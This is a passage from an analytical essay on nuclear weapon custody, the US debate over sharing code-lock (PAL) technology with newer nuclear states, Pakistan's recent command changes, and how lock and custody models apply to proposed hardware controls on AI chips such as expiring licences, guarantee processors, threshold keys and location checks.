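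Rivals for power can also seek the codes as a prize. Peter Feaver, commenting on the cases in Sokolski and Tertrais, observes that control of nuclear weapons symbolized who governed. When President Yeltsin had a heart attack in 1995, his security chief took the nuclear briefcase and reportedly declared, "Whoever has the button has the power." Feaver tentatively proposes judging any group that claims to govern by whether it keeps the weapons safe, which would give rivals a reason to take good care of them. He recognizes that this test would have obliged the United States to accept the coup plotters of August 1991.

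Concentrated control can also strengthen a lawful government. Tertrais argues that nuclear weapons helped de Gaulle establish his authority over the French armed forces. In 1962 de Gaulle proposed that voters elect the president directly, partly because he thought this would give him the legitimacy to decide alone on nuclear use. A code lock is as useful to a junta as to an elected president, so whether concentrated control is desirable depends on who holds the codes and how that person can be removed from office.

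The alternative is to divide control among custodians who do not trust one another. China did this during the Cultural Revolution, which Mao Zedong began in 1966. Until 1979, an organization called 22 Base kept the warheads under a defense science commission, outside the missile forces' chain of command. During this time, Lin Biao, Mao's designated successor, raised the army's readiness without permission. Mark Stokes thinks Mao saw this as an attempt to gain control of the nuclear weapons. Because the warheads were stored separately, commanding the missile units would not have been enough to gain that control. However, separate storage also left China more exposed to a disarming first strike.

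Dividing custody between rival organizations protects against a plot only if at least one of them would refuse to join it. In 1991, the leaders of the Soviet army and the KGB both feared that the country was breaking up, and they joined the same coup attempt.

A custodian strong enough to refuse a plotter can also refuse the ruler. After the Soviet Union dissolved, Shaposhnikov controlled two of the three nuclear briefcases for two or three months. According to Giles, he tried to act as the equal of a head of state and to dictate nuclear policy to the politicians. Dividing control reduces the risk that someone will steal all of it, but it also gives each custodian bargaining power.

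Splitting the codes is a compromise between the two methods, but its effect depends on who holds the parts. Time reported in 1992 that Yeltsin's briefcase worked only together with Shaposhnikov's, and that a third, usually kept by the defense ministry, could replace either one. If this was accurate, Yeltsin needed the military's cooperation, but the military might have been able to act without him. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian nuclear expert, later proposed giving the chief of staff's briefcase to the prime minister, which would have put two of the three in civilian hands. The government did not adopt the idea.

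After the coup, the leaders' bodyguards moved out of the KGB into a separate service, and in December 1991 Yeltsin set up another agency to run government communications. No single service could then isolate the president as the KGB had isolated Gorbachev at Foros. Tsypkin notes, however, that under Vladimir Putin government communications became part of the Federal Protection Service, which also supplies the bodyguards. The service answers only to the president, but it again has both of the powers the KGB used against Gorbachev.

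## Whether to give lock technology to newer nuclear states

A nuclear weapon stolen in one country could explode in another, so governments have reason to care how well rivals control their arsenals. The United States has had code locks since the 1960s and could help newer nuclear states build their own. It told the Soviet Union about the locks, secretly advised France, exchanged information with Russia, and refused to share the technology with China and Pakistan.

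Harold Agnew, the physicist who had suggested an electronic lock to members of Congress in 1960, said of the lock technology that "anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this" (Sanger and Broad, 2007, *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms*). He gave India, Pakistan, China and Iran as examples, although Iran had no nuclear weapons.

### The case for helping

A lock protects outsiders from unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, whatever they think of the government that owns it, and does not increase the weapon's power or range. Refusing to share locks does little to weaken a state that already has nuclear weapons, but makes it easier for a thief or a disobedient officer to use one.

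Many US government experts applied this reasoning to Pakistan, whose arsenal they considered among the most vulnerable to terrorists. *PALs for Pals* (McDermott, 2009), an article in a college journal, quotes a study that found that serving Pakistani officers working with al-Qaeda had twice nearly killed President Pervez Musharraf. If such officers could get near the president, others might get near the warheads. A lock would still hinder a disloyal guard, as long as someone else held the code.

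Help with code locks is probably most useful in a state's first years with nuclear weapons. According to Luongo and Salik's *Building Confidence in Pakistan's Nuclear Security*, Pakistan's warheads originally had no code locks. American help might have allowed Pakistan to add them sooner.

Publishing basic information about PALs would have been a more modest form of help. In *No PALs For Paks*, Lewis (2007) recalls that a friend proposed this in a 1999 newspaper article, arguing that that year's military coup in Pakistan showed the need for it. Any state could have used the information without signing an agreement or letting foreign engineers near its warheads.

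### Whether locks encourage readiness

Peter Feaver warned that locks could lead a newer nuclear state to replace a stronger safeguard with a weaker one. If the state keeps its weapons disassembled, its leaders may trust a lock enough to decide that they can safely keep the weapons assembled and ready. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan* also raises the possibility that technical protection against unauthorized use could make weapons "more deployable or usable".

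How much this matters depends on how far the state's behavior changes. Suppose that misuse is possible only while the weapons are assembled. The risk is then proportional to

time assembled × chance that the lock fails

Suppose a state without locks assembles its weapons for ten days a year, during crises, and any unauthorized attempt to use an assembled weapon would succeed. The state then acquires a lock that fails against one attempt in ten. If nothing else changes, the risk falls by 90 percent. But if the state now keeps its weapons assembled for more than 100 days a year, the risk is higher than before. If it keeps them assembled all year, the lock would have to stop more than 97 percent of attempts to keep the risk from rising. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a good lock can compensate for a moderate increase in readiness and may not compensate for a permanent one.

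American history gives Feaver some support, since the prospect of locks helped justify sending about 1,000 more warheads to Europe in 1962. Soviet history is evidence against his view, because the Soviet Union put warheads on its silo missiles to have them ready, apparently before it had effective locks. If a frightened state will assemble its weapons anyway, withholding locks removes a safeguard and achieves nothing. Feaver's warning is therefore more persuasive for a state that still hesitates to assemble its weapons than for one that has already decided to.

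### Rewarding proliferation

Opponents of sharing also say that help would reward states for building nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts think any assistance would signal American acceptance of the Indian and Pakistani arsenals. In a law for fiscal 2003, Congress supported working with both countries to protect their weapons from theft and unauthorized use, but the legislators who negotiated the text added that holding such talks with either country would not mean recognizing it as a nuclear weapon state.

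A lock is a small reward, and it is hard to imagine a government enduring years of sanctions to get one. The objection to offering locks is stronger when a state might still give up its weapons. After Pakistan's 1998 tests, the Clinton administration hoped to persuade it to disarm, and offering locks would have suggested that Washington expected Pakistan to keep its weapons. According to Sanger and Broad, the Bush administration had entirely abandoned that hope, so the objection was weaker after September 2001.

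### The treaty

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognized nuclear weapon states to "assist, encourage, or induce any non-nuclear-weapon State to manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons. The treaty counts a country as a nuclear weapon state only if it exploded a device before 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet that test, but India and Pakistan count as non-nuclear-weapon states even though they have nuclear weapons.

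Advocates of sharing can argue that a lock does not help Pakistan manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons, because Pakistan already has them. McDermott considers the legal obstacles a leftover from the Cold War. Opponents can reply that Pakistan is still making warheads and that a modern lock is part of the warhead.

The strength of each argument depends on the design of the lock. Like a fence or a vault, a padlock over an arming socket protects a finished weapon from outside. The PALs that protect best against a skilled thief sit deep inside the weapon, so engineers have to plan for them when they design and build it. Helping with such a lock looks much more like helping to manufacture a weapon, so these locks are the hardest to reconcile with Article I.

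The clause about assistance does not bar the United States from advising France or China on their weapons, since both are nuclear weapon states under the treaty. American secrecy law is a separate obstacle because it restricts sharing weapon designs with any foreign government. The lawyers claimed that the lock technology was classified, but Agnew called that claim "nonsense".

### Soviet officials and French scientists

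American officials told Soviet officials about the new locks in 1962 and 1963, before the treaty existed. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, also described them in a public speech in Michigan. The United States wanted Soviet weapons to be safe from unauthorized use too, and it revealed little by mentioning a combination lock. Soviet engineers could build their own once they had the idea, and they eventually did.

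France received more detailed advice in secret. Starting in the early 1970s, American scientists listened to French descriptions of possible warhead designs and indicated whether the French were on the right track. Officials called this "negative guidance" or "20 questions". Sanger and Broad present it as a way around legal prohibitions, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Judging by Article I of the treaty, however, American law was probably the main obstacle.

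The method kept American drawings from the French, but even brief answers can convey a lot of information. Twenty yes-or-no answers can in principle distinguish among 2²⁰, or about a million, possibilities. The talks also went beyond security, since they were meant to help France improve its warheads. Opponents of sharing could cite this as a warning, because scientists who discuss how to protect a warhead will find it hard to avoid discussing how it works.

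### China and Russia in the 1990s

Chinese scientists already had some contact with their American counterparts when China asked for help with locks in the 1990s. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that cooperation in nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety followed the political opening of the early 1970s, and that China was eager to learn. But the Clinton administration refused to share PALs. Its experts feared that the technology would improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American systems worked.

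In 1999 a House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Some specialists disputed parts of its report, but the accusation made cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories politically very difficult. This helps explain why the laboratories did not build enough trust to reverse the original refusal, which came before the report.

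Contact is still limited. NTI (2026), a nuclear security nonprofit, reports that rivalry between the two governments has derailed their official engagement on the subject. NTI held unofficial talks with two Chinese organizations near Beijing in July 2026.

The United States treated Russia very differently. From 1994 to 2007, American and Russian specialists exchanged information on warhead safety and security, and both governments declassified warhead information to make this easier. Under a separate program that began in 1991, the United States paid for storage containers, bulletproof blankets and secure rail cars. Much of this help was simple. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Energy gave blankets to guards at nuclear sites after learning that they were leaving their posts to collect firewood.

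American cooperation with Russia is an imperfect precedent for newer nuclear states. Russia already had its own code locks, so specialists from the two countries were comparing mature systems. Russia had also agreed to reduce its arsenal, and American aid paid for storing and moving weapons that were leaving service, so it did not make the remaining weapons more ready to use. India and Pakistan were not reducing their arsenals, and Pakistan feared that an enemy might strike its weapons first. Gathering warheads in a few well-guarded stores would have protected them from terrorists but made them easier for an enemy to destroy.

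### Pakistan and the hidden switch

The American government debated sharing nuclear security techniques with Pakistan after the 1998 tests and again after the attacks of September 2001. Weapons scientists favored sharing them. State Department and other officials ruled that it would violate the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and American law, and some feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons. The Bush administration decided not to share permissive action links (PALs), the code locks used on American weapons.

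It gave simpler help instead. By November 2007 it had spent almost $100 million on a secret program to secure Pakistan's weapons and nuclear material, just under 1 percent of all known American aid to Pakistan since the attacks. The money paid for fences, surveillance systems, helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for tracking material. It also paid to train Pakistani personnel in the United States and to start a training center in Pakistan, which was still far from complete.

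Pakistan often refused to show the Americans where or how it used the equipment, because it did not want to reveal the locations of its weapons. A former official told Sanger and Broad that "you are never sure what you really accomplished". Many Pakistani officers suspected that the program's real purpose was to find the arsenal and, if necessary, disable it.

They similarly suspected that American lock parts in a Pakistani warhead might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States disable the weapon. There is no public evidence that the United States planned this, but the fear was reasonable because a good PAL is very hard to inspect. A Pakistani engineer who opened one to look for a hidden switch could set off its tamper response and ruin the weapon. Some American PALs also accept a code that disables the weapon, so a kill switch would not have required a new invention.

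The United States could have provided drawings and advice so that Pakistani engineers could build the lock and check each part. Pakistan would have found this lock easier to trust than a finished American one, but the drawings and advice would have revealed more about American designs. The engineers would probably also have needed help fitting the lock into their own warheads, and so would have had to describe those warheads to Americans.

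### Ding's explanation

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) tried to explain why the United States shares such technology with some countries and withholds it from others. He used archives and 20 interviews to compare the cases of the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia.

Ding argues that whether a state can share lock technology depends chiefly on how complex it is. An official can describe a simple lock in a conversation or a speech, but a complex lock depends on skills and details that engineers learn through practice and cannot fully write down, so scientists from the two countries have to work together closely. They also have to trust each other, since each side may learn secrets about the other's weapons. Ding concludes that a state cannot transfer a complex lock without this trusted contact, even if it wants to.

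| Case | Technology in question | Contact between weapons scientists | Did Article I forbid assistance? | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1962–63 | Early, simple locks | Very little | No treaty yet | Told Soviet officials about the locks |
| China, 1990s | Complex locks | Some, with little trust | No | Refused |
| Pakistan, after 1998 | Complex locks and basic security equipment | Very little | Disputed | Refused the locks, gave the equipment |
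| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex warhead security | Regular and trusted | No | Exchanged information |

All four outcomes fit Ding's explanation. Pakistan fits especially well because the United States treated simple and complex technology differently in the same country at the same time. France also fits, although it was not one of his cases. It was an ally, and its scientists received advice on complex matters through regular private talks.

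### Other explanations for the same cases

Sanger and Broad write that the administration decided it could not share PALs with Pakistan "because of legal restrictions", which supports a legal explanation rather than Ding's. If they are right, the United States would have refused even if American and Pakistani scientists had known and trusted each other for years.

But the law does not fully explain what the United States did in Pakistan. A 2001 legal analysis found that giving Pakistan's weapons program even protective gear would be illegal. The administration then gave Pakistan a great deal of it. Its lawyers may have distinguished between guarding a weapon and modifying its internal parts, or officials may have taken the law more seriously when they already had other reasons to refuse. The United States also refused to help China, although the treaty did not prohibit it from doing so.

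The legal explanation is hard to separate from Ding's because a refusal to share complex locks fits both. These locks are usually inside the weapon, so sharing them requires close cooperation between scientists and also counts more clearly as help with manufacturing.

One political explanation is that American officials considered how much the recipient could learn about building weapons. Friendly relations alone explain little, since the United States told the Soviet Union about its locks during one of the most dangerous periods of the Cold War and refused to share them with Pakistan while treating it as a major ally outside NATO. The Soviet Union could learn almost nothing about building weapons from hearing about a combination lock, and Russia in the 1990s already had advanced warheads that American advice was unlikely to improve much. China and especially Pakistan had more to gain. This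 explanation fits the four cases as well as Ding's does, and it matches the fears that officials expressed about China and Pakistan.

Separate storage may also have reduced Pakistan's interest in foreign locks, since a state that keeps its warheads disassembled has less need for a lock and less reason to accept a risky foreign one. But China also stored its warheads separately and still asked for American help with locks.

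Four cases are too few to rule out these rival explanations. Three explanations with two possible values each, such as a legal ban or no ban, can combine in eight ways, and four cases can cover at most half of those combinations. The explanations also influence one another. Scientists build trust when their governments allow them to meet, and the Cox report shows how quickly politics can end the meetings. Trust may therefore be one way politics affects sharing, rather than a separate cause.

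The most useful additional case would be a country whose scientists had close, trusted contact with American scientists but whose government could not legally receive locks. If the United States helped anyway, that would suggest trust mattered more than law. A successful transfer of a complex lock between scientists who barely knew each other would be strong evidence against Ding's argument, but no case of either kind has come to light.

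Ding's argument is most convincing as a claim about a necessary condition. Even a president who ignored the law and the fear of disclosure would have needed Pakistani engineers to describe their warheads to Americans, and they were unwilling even to say where they used the night-vision goggles.

### Pakistan's own locks

Pakistan says it solved the problem without American locks. Samar Mubarakmand, one of its leading weapons scientists, told a television interviewer in 2004 that each warhead had a code lock. General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the nuclear program's central administration, publicly confirmed in November 2006 that Pakistan used locks. McDermott wrote three years later that Pakistan had none, but gave no evidence strong enough to outweigh the two officials' statements.

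Both men had an interest in reassuring foreign governments, and a claim that a lock exists does not show how strong it is. The lock might be a switch that a technician could bypass in an hour, or a device as hard to defeat as a late-model American PAL. Khan (2019), a former brigadier in the Pakistani army, is more cautious than the officials in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*. He thinks the warheads "likely have some codes" built in during assembly, but he doubts that Pakistan's technical controls match those of the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War.

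Pakistan may not need equally strong locks in peacetime, because it also relies on separate custody. The Strategic Plans Division, a military organization founded in 1999, keeps the warheads in stores that its own security force guards. The army, navy and air force each have a strategic command, which trains with the missiles or aircraft at its own bases. Luongo and Salik also report that Pakistan is believed to remove the nuclear cores from the weapons, although Kidwai said crews could assemble the weapons very quickly.

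The division is a military body, unlike the American Atomic Energy Commission, which was a civilian agency. An army general heads it, and its staff of more than 100 officers comes from all three services. The Soviet 12th Main Directorate was also military, but the division has much wider powers. It prepares operational plans, supervises weapons development, manages budgets and controls the movement of nuclear forces.

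According to Khan, the division also releases the codes after the National Command Authority, a body of ministers and senior officers under the prime minister, orders the use of a weapon. So in peacetime the same organization keeps both the warheads and the codes. The lock adds little protection against a conspiracy in the division's leadership, though it may stop a guard who has no access to the codes. It becomes much more useful after the division hands a warhead to a missile unit, which then has everything it needs to use the weapon except the code.

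Pakistan also screens its personnel. According to Luongo and Salik, three intelligence agencies and the division itself investigate anyone in a sensitive post and repeat the checks every two years. Two people, or perhaps three in some cases, must authenticate the codes in an order to release weapons. These arrangements partly copy the American program for screening nuclear personnel. Pakistan could adopt American procedures without installing an American device that might contain a hidden kill switch.

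### Short-range weapons

Separate custody will be harder to maintain in a war. In 2011 Pakistan introduced Nasr, a missile with a range of 60 to 70 kilometers. It is meant to deter a sudden Indian attack with conventional forces, which Pakistan's smaller army might not be able to stop. Because of its short range, crews would have to move it close to the fighting.

Khan expects Pakistan to move such weapons out of their peacetime bases in a crisis. Dispersed weapons are harder for India to destroy than stored ones, but more exposed to accidents, theft and unauthorized use. Pakistan would then depend on codes and crews, as the United States did at its NATO bases, but the weapons would be on its own territory, with no allied host to restrain.

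Pakistani officials insist that the National Command Authority would keep control of all weapons throughout a war. Field commanders of conventional forces take no part in decisions on nuclear use, and the nuclear forces have a separate communication network with several backups. But Khan mentions contingency plans to delegate authority in advance, which would work only if units near the front also received their codes early.

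In August 2025 Pakistan announced a separate Army Rocket Force Command. According to Small Wars Journal's *Pakistan's Army Rocket Force* (2025), it concentrates on conventional missiles, while nuclear delivery systems remain under the Strategic Plans Division. Crews who fire conventional missiles therefore have no routine access to nuclear ones.

Nasr is also relevant to Feaver's warning. Pakistani officials claimed to have locks by 2004, seven years before the missile appeared, so confidence in locks could have encouraged the move away from a relaxed nuclear posture. Khan gives a more direct explanation, tracing the move to the military crises of 1999 and 2001–2002 and to India's plans for a rapid attack. Pakistan might well have built the missile even without locks. The American refusal did not keep Pakistan from planning to deploy assembled weapons near a front line.

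### The command changes of 2025 and 2026

Until November 2025 the Strategic Plans Division came under the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, a different officer from the army chief. The 27th amendment to Pakistan's constitution abolished the chairman's post and created a chief of defense forces. Field Marshal Asim Munir is both army chief and chief of defense forces. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) describes him as having full command over the division.

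The amendment also created the post of commander of the National Strategic Command to take over the chairman's role as nuclear manager, as Dawn's *President appoints Field Marshal Munir as country’s first chief of defence forces* reports. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif appointed General Aamer Raza to the post in July 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *PM appoints Gen Aamer as CNSC* (2026).

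The prime minister must choose this commander from serving army generals on the recommendation of the chief of defense forces. Dawn's *President approves Nishan-i-Imtiaz for new strategic command chief* (2026) says the new office brings together the strategic commands of the army, navy and air force. *Pakistan Army*, a profile by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), states that the commander reports through the army's chain of command. The Quint's *Pakistan Military Restructure Puts Nuclear Command Under Tight Control*, an opinion article, notes that Raza has not served in the Strategic Plans Division or in the army's own strategic command.

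The prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority, which keeps the final say over nuclear use. StratNews Global reports speculation that the authority's role will be only "informational", with the division continuing as its secretariat. Khan doubted that a prime minister really had full command in nuclear matters even under the old rules.

Pakistan still appears to have one organization for the warheads and others for the missiles and aircraft, although it is unclear how the Strategic Plans Division and the new commander will divide their work. A missile unit would still have trouble obtaining a warhead on its own. But the organizations that hold the warheads and those that operate the missiles and aircraft now all answer to the army chief. Under the old arrangement they all answered to the chairman, who did not also command the army.

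The practical change may be smaller than the legal one. Pakistan's president handed control of nuclear matters to the army chief in 1993, and the military has dominated them ever since. When Musharraf, then army chief, seized power in 1999, he did not need to capture the weapons because the military already had them. Another coup led by an army chief would probably not involve a struggle for the warheads either.

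The arrangement is more worrying if other officers challenge the army chief, or if he wants to use a weapon against the prime minister's wishes. Parliament can remove a chief of defense forces only by a two-thirds majority. The custodians and the missile units would both receive their orders through him, much as Soviet custodians and aircrews answered to Marshal Yazov in August 1991. An American lock would not have solved this problem, because Pakistan's leaders would still have decided who held the codes.

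## Which model fits cryptographic controls on AI

Jason Matheny, of RAND, has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses a system in which a large training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, could start only after several parties had approved it. The paper cites PALs as a precedent because they "require multiple authorized individuals" to unlock a weapon.

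This description merges a lock with a rule about who holds its code. A PAL checks only whether the code is correct, so one person who knows all the digits can open it, and so can two people who know half each. The American military sometimes split a code between two people, but it could have dropped that practice without changing the lock.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) instead compares shared approval of training runs to a two-person rule. This is a closer analogy, since both require agreement between people. Ansari rates shared approval as speculative. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled who would sign, how they would manage their keys, or what would happen if one of them did not respond.

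The comparison could apply to AI chips or to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

### Licenses that run out

Offline licensing is the proposal most like a PAL. A chip works only while it has a license from a regulator, and each license permits a set amount of computation. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a manufacturer could add by updating the firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs a chip.

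In this design, a license is a small file containing the ID of the chip it applies to, a serial number and the amount of work it permits. The regulator signs the file with a private key, which is a secret number. The chip stores the matching public key, which it can use to check a signature but not to produce one.

When the chip starts, it checks the license's signature and chip ID, and checks that its serial number is higher than that of any license already used. It then records the license as used, begins work and counts down the allowance. At zero it stops until the owner supplies another license. Petrie's example permits 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in just under eight days.

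Each license therefore works once, on one chip, whereas a PAL code opens every weapon in its group until someone changes it. The same signature also proves that the permission is genuine and opens the lock, functions that nuclear forces divide between an authorization message and an enabling code.

Because licenses expire, a regulator can disable a chip that it cannot reach. If an owner kept the chip offline in a shielded building, no "off" signal would reach it, but its license would still run out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the system as a "controllable pause button" for a national regulator or a treaty body. However, an owner could hoard licenses before a pause, much as a commander who received a code in advance could use it after losing contact with headquarters. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licenses before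 they issue more.

The owner of an AI chip is also a likely attacker. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that one of the main purposes of chip security has been to protect users' privacy. But a license has to withstand the user, who can open the machine and tamper with the meter that counts the work or the mechanism that stops it. The United States had a similar problem at NATO bases, where the host country's forces surrounded the weapons.

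Petrie thought the firmware version could be ready within a year but would be vulnerable to physical attack. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie then proposed building thousands of separate locks into each chip. Each lock would control a simple operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and block it when that lock's allowance ran out. Ten thousand such locks would take up about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the locks without damaging the circuits beside them. PAL designers had the same aim when they put the lock deep inside the warhead.

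In April 2026, Ansari still classed hardware off-switches as needing research and development. Ansari cites estimates that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware, and that it would take another four years to come into wide enough use.

### A guarantee processor and encrypted weights

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more ambitious device called a flexHEG. It puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, that handles everything passing between the AI chip and the outside world. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a tamper response erases the device's secret keys. It could also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip, and in this respect the device resembles a late-model PAL.

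A guarantee processor could do more than a PAL, which has no information about the target of the weapon it locks. The processor can read the instructions and data going to the AI chip, so it could allow small computations while refusing a large training run that lacks a license. It could also certify that a developer used less than a certain amount of computing power to train a model, without revealing how the developer trained it.

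Inspectors would find this useful. They can measure how far a nuclear plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* makes the point that permitted and prohibited computations leave no different physical traces in a data center. (*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) is a proposal for a single, government-backed AI program.)

The guarantee processor could also protect model weights by encrypting them before they leave the device, so that only other approved devices could decrypt them. The developer could then send the model to a data center in a less trusted country, where customers could use it but not extract it or remove its safeguards.

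Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the device is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. They leave open who would set its rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments.

### Splitting a key among several holders

Several governments or agencies can control the locks together with a threshold key, a cryptographic key divided among holders so that a set number of them must combine their parts to use it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. It uses a polynomial, which is a straight line when two parts are required.

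Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The three holders receive the values of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11
- f(3) = 16, which is 5 modulo 11

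The key is the value of the line at x = 0. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work it out. For the holders of the first two shares, the formula is

f(0) = 2 × f(1) − f(2) = 2(10) − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11

A single share reveals nothing about the key. The first holder knows that the line passes through 10 at x = 1, but each of the 11 possible keys has exactly one slope that makes this true. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, all 11 keys remain equally likely. The same reasoning applies to real keys, which are far larger.

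Once two holders have combined their shares, whoever did the calculation knows the whole key and can use it again alone. Designers can avoid this by having each party sign separately and the chip count the signatures. Petrie's 2024 design allows this, with signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators as an example threshold.

Choosing a threshold involves the same conflict as the always/never rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each holder independently has a 1 in 100 chance of agreeing to a misuse and a 1 in 20 chance of being unreachable when a proper request arrives.

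| Approval needed from | Chance of misuse | Chance that a proper request fails |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 1% | 5% |
| Any two of three holders | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three holders | 0.0001% | 14% |

Under these assumptions, two-of-three approval is better than a single holder on both counts. But the result depends on the holders being independent of one another, which mathematics cannot guarantee. If all three work for the same company and its chief executive can order them to sign, the chance of misuse is close to the chance that the chief executive wants it.

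### Whether a divided key amounts to a separate agency

There is a good argument that a threshold key builds separate institutions into the lock. If an AI company, its regulator and a foreign government each hold a share, nobody at the data center can open the lock, even after capturing the site. Soldiers at Site Baker could have overpowered the few civilian custodians, but the missing shares of a threshold key could be on another continent.

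A key share, however, gives its holder only a vote. A custodian has the weapon, can see whether anyone has moved it and can ask why a bomber crew wants it, whereas the holder of a share knows only what the other parties report. Sastry and colleagues recognize that people who vote on a training run need to know enough about it to judge the danger, but that the developer may regard those details as trade secrets.

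The number of decisions also makes judgment difficult. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand locks each and two licenses per lock per day, which comes to two billion licenses a day. Computers would have to issue nearly all of them automatically. The holders would approve a general policy and could stop the licenses in an emergency. In routine use, however, they would resemble the custodians of 1956, who had to release a weapon if the code word matched.

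Proposals also differ on whether the license issuer should be independent. CNAS (2024), a Washington research organization, suggested that either the chip's manufacturer or a regulator could renew licenses. Petrie thinks manufacturers should not decide, because refusing a license would bring them bad publicity. A manufacturer also wants to keep its customers, so it has less reason than a rival agency to refuse them licenses.

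Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a way to build more of the separation into the device itself. Two rival blocs of countries would each design and make a guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also supply an enclosure, with one nested inside the other. Neither bloc would have to trust the other's components, because its own would keep any weakness hidden in them from being exploited.

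This arrangement protects against a dishonest manufacturer and a threshold key protects against a dishonest key holder, so a device could use both. But the two processors would only apply rules that people had already agreed on, so they could not detect an unwise order that satisfied those rules. A threshold key divides the authority to open a lock, but it comes close to separate custody only if the holders have different superiors, their own sources of information and enough time to refuse.

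### How well chips fit the two models

Like nuclear weapons, chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. But an owner may hold chips for years, uses them every day and needs thousands of them to train a leading model. These differences affect how well a lock works.

A lock that only delays an attacker offers less protection when the attacker owns the chip and has time to break it. If smugglers take chips to a rival country, the regulator may not notice for months and probably has no way to recover them. Ansari argues that governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering rather than hardware nobody can defeat. Evidence of tampering helps only if somebody can inspect the chips or respond in some other way, such as by ending further sales.

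Locks on AI chips have an advantage over locks on bombs because an attacker would have to bypass many of them. Stealing a single bomb would be a catastrophe, whereas a single chip is of little use for training a leading model. Petrie therefore aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. If a skilled team needed a day to bypass the lock on each chip, unlocking 10,000 would take more than 27 years, and newer chips would make them obsolete long before then.

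However, this advantage disappears if one discovery opens every chip, as a firmware flaw or a stolen signing key would. Petrie therefore suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, much like the group codes for PALs.

AI chips are in constant use, which creates a further difficulty. A fault in a licensing system would stop legitimate work within days, whereas a fault in a PAL may go unnoticed for years because the PAL stays locked for almost the whole life of the weapon. Chip owners would therefore press for long licenses and generous exceptions. Petrie proposes licenses that last several days, to leave time to repair a broken connection. He also notes that the chips would be permanently disabled if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key.

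Separate custody is already possible for chips, because many developers rent computing power from cloud companies and never possess the hardware. Ansari describes cutting off a customer's access as a widely used measure that needs no new technology. A cloud company can also see how many chips a customer is using and how much power they draw. Petrie himself calls direct physical control of data centers the most straightforward way to govern chips.

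But a cloud company is often a weak custodian. Sastry and colleagues point out that it profits from granting access and suggest that regulators should set the conditions while the company enforces them. Customers can also divide their work among several companies or move to a country with looser rules. The largest developers may own their data centers, in which case the user and the custodian are the same organization.

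Separate custody therefore fits chips that stay in the data center of an independent, strictly regulated provider. For chips sold to their users, especially abroad, a lock is the only realistic control after the sale.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

American legislation in 2026 is less ambitious than either model. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have gone somewhere unauthorized. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and accepts several methods, including periodic inspections and automatic location checks (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

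In November 2026, legislators were considering the act and two other chip-security bills for the Senate's annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman expected the final text in December.

An automatic location check uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, which the chip signs with a private key and returns. If the round trip takes at most 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Several servers can narrow down the area. An owner can make the chip appear farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light.

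The owner may still be able to cheat by using a private line. Internet signals travel by indirect routes, so the servers have to allow for some delay, and a faster connection can make a chip seem closer than it is. The check also fails if the owner can read the chip's private key. O'Gara and colleagues describe this worse attack, in which the owner extracts the key and installs it in another device at the approved location.

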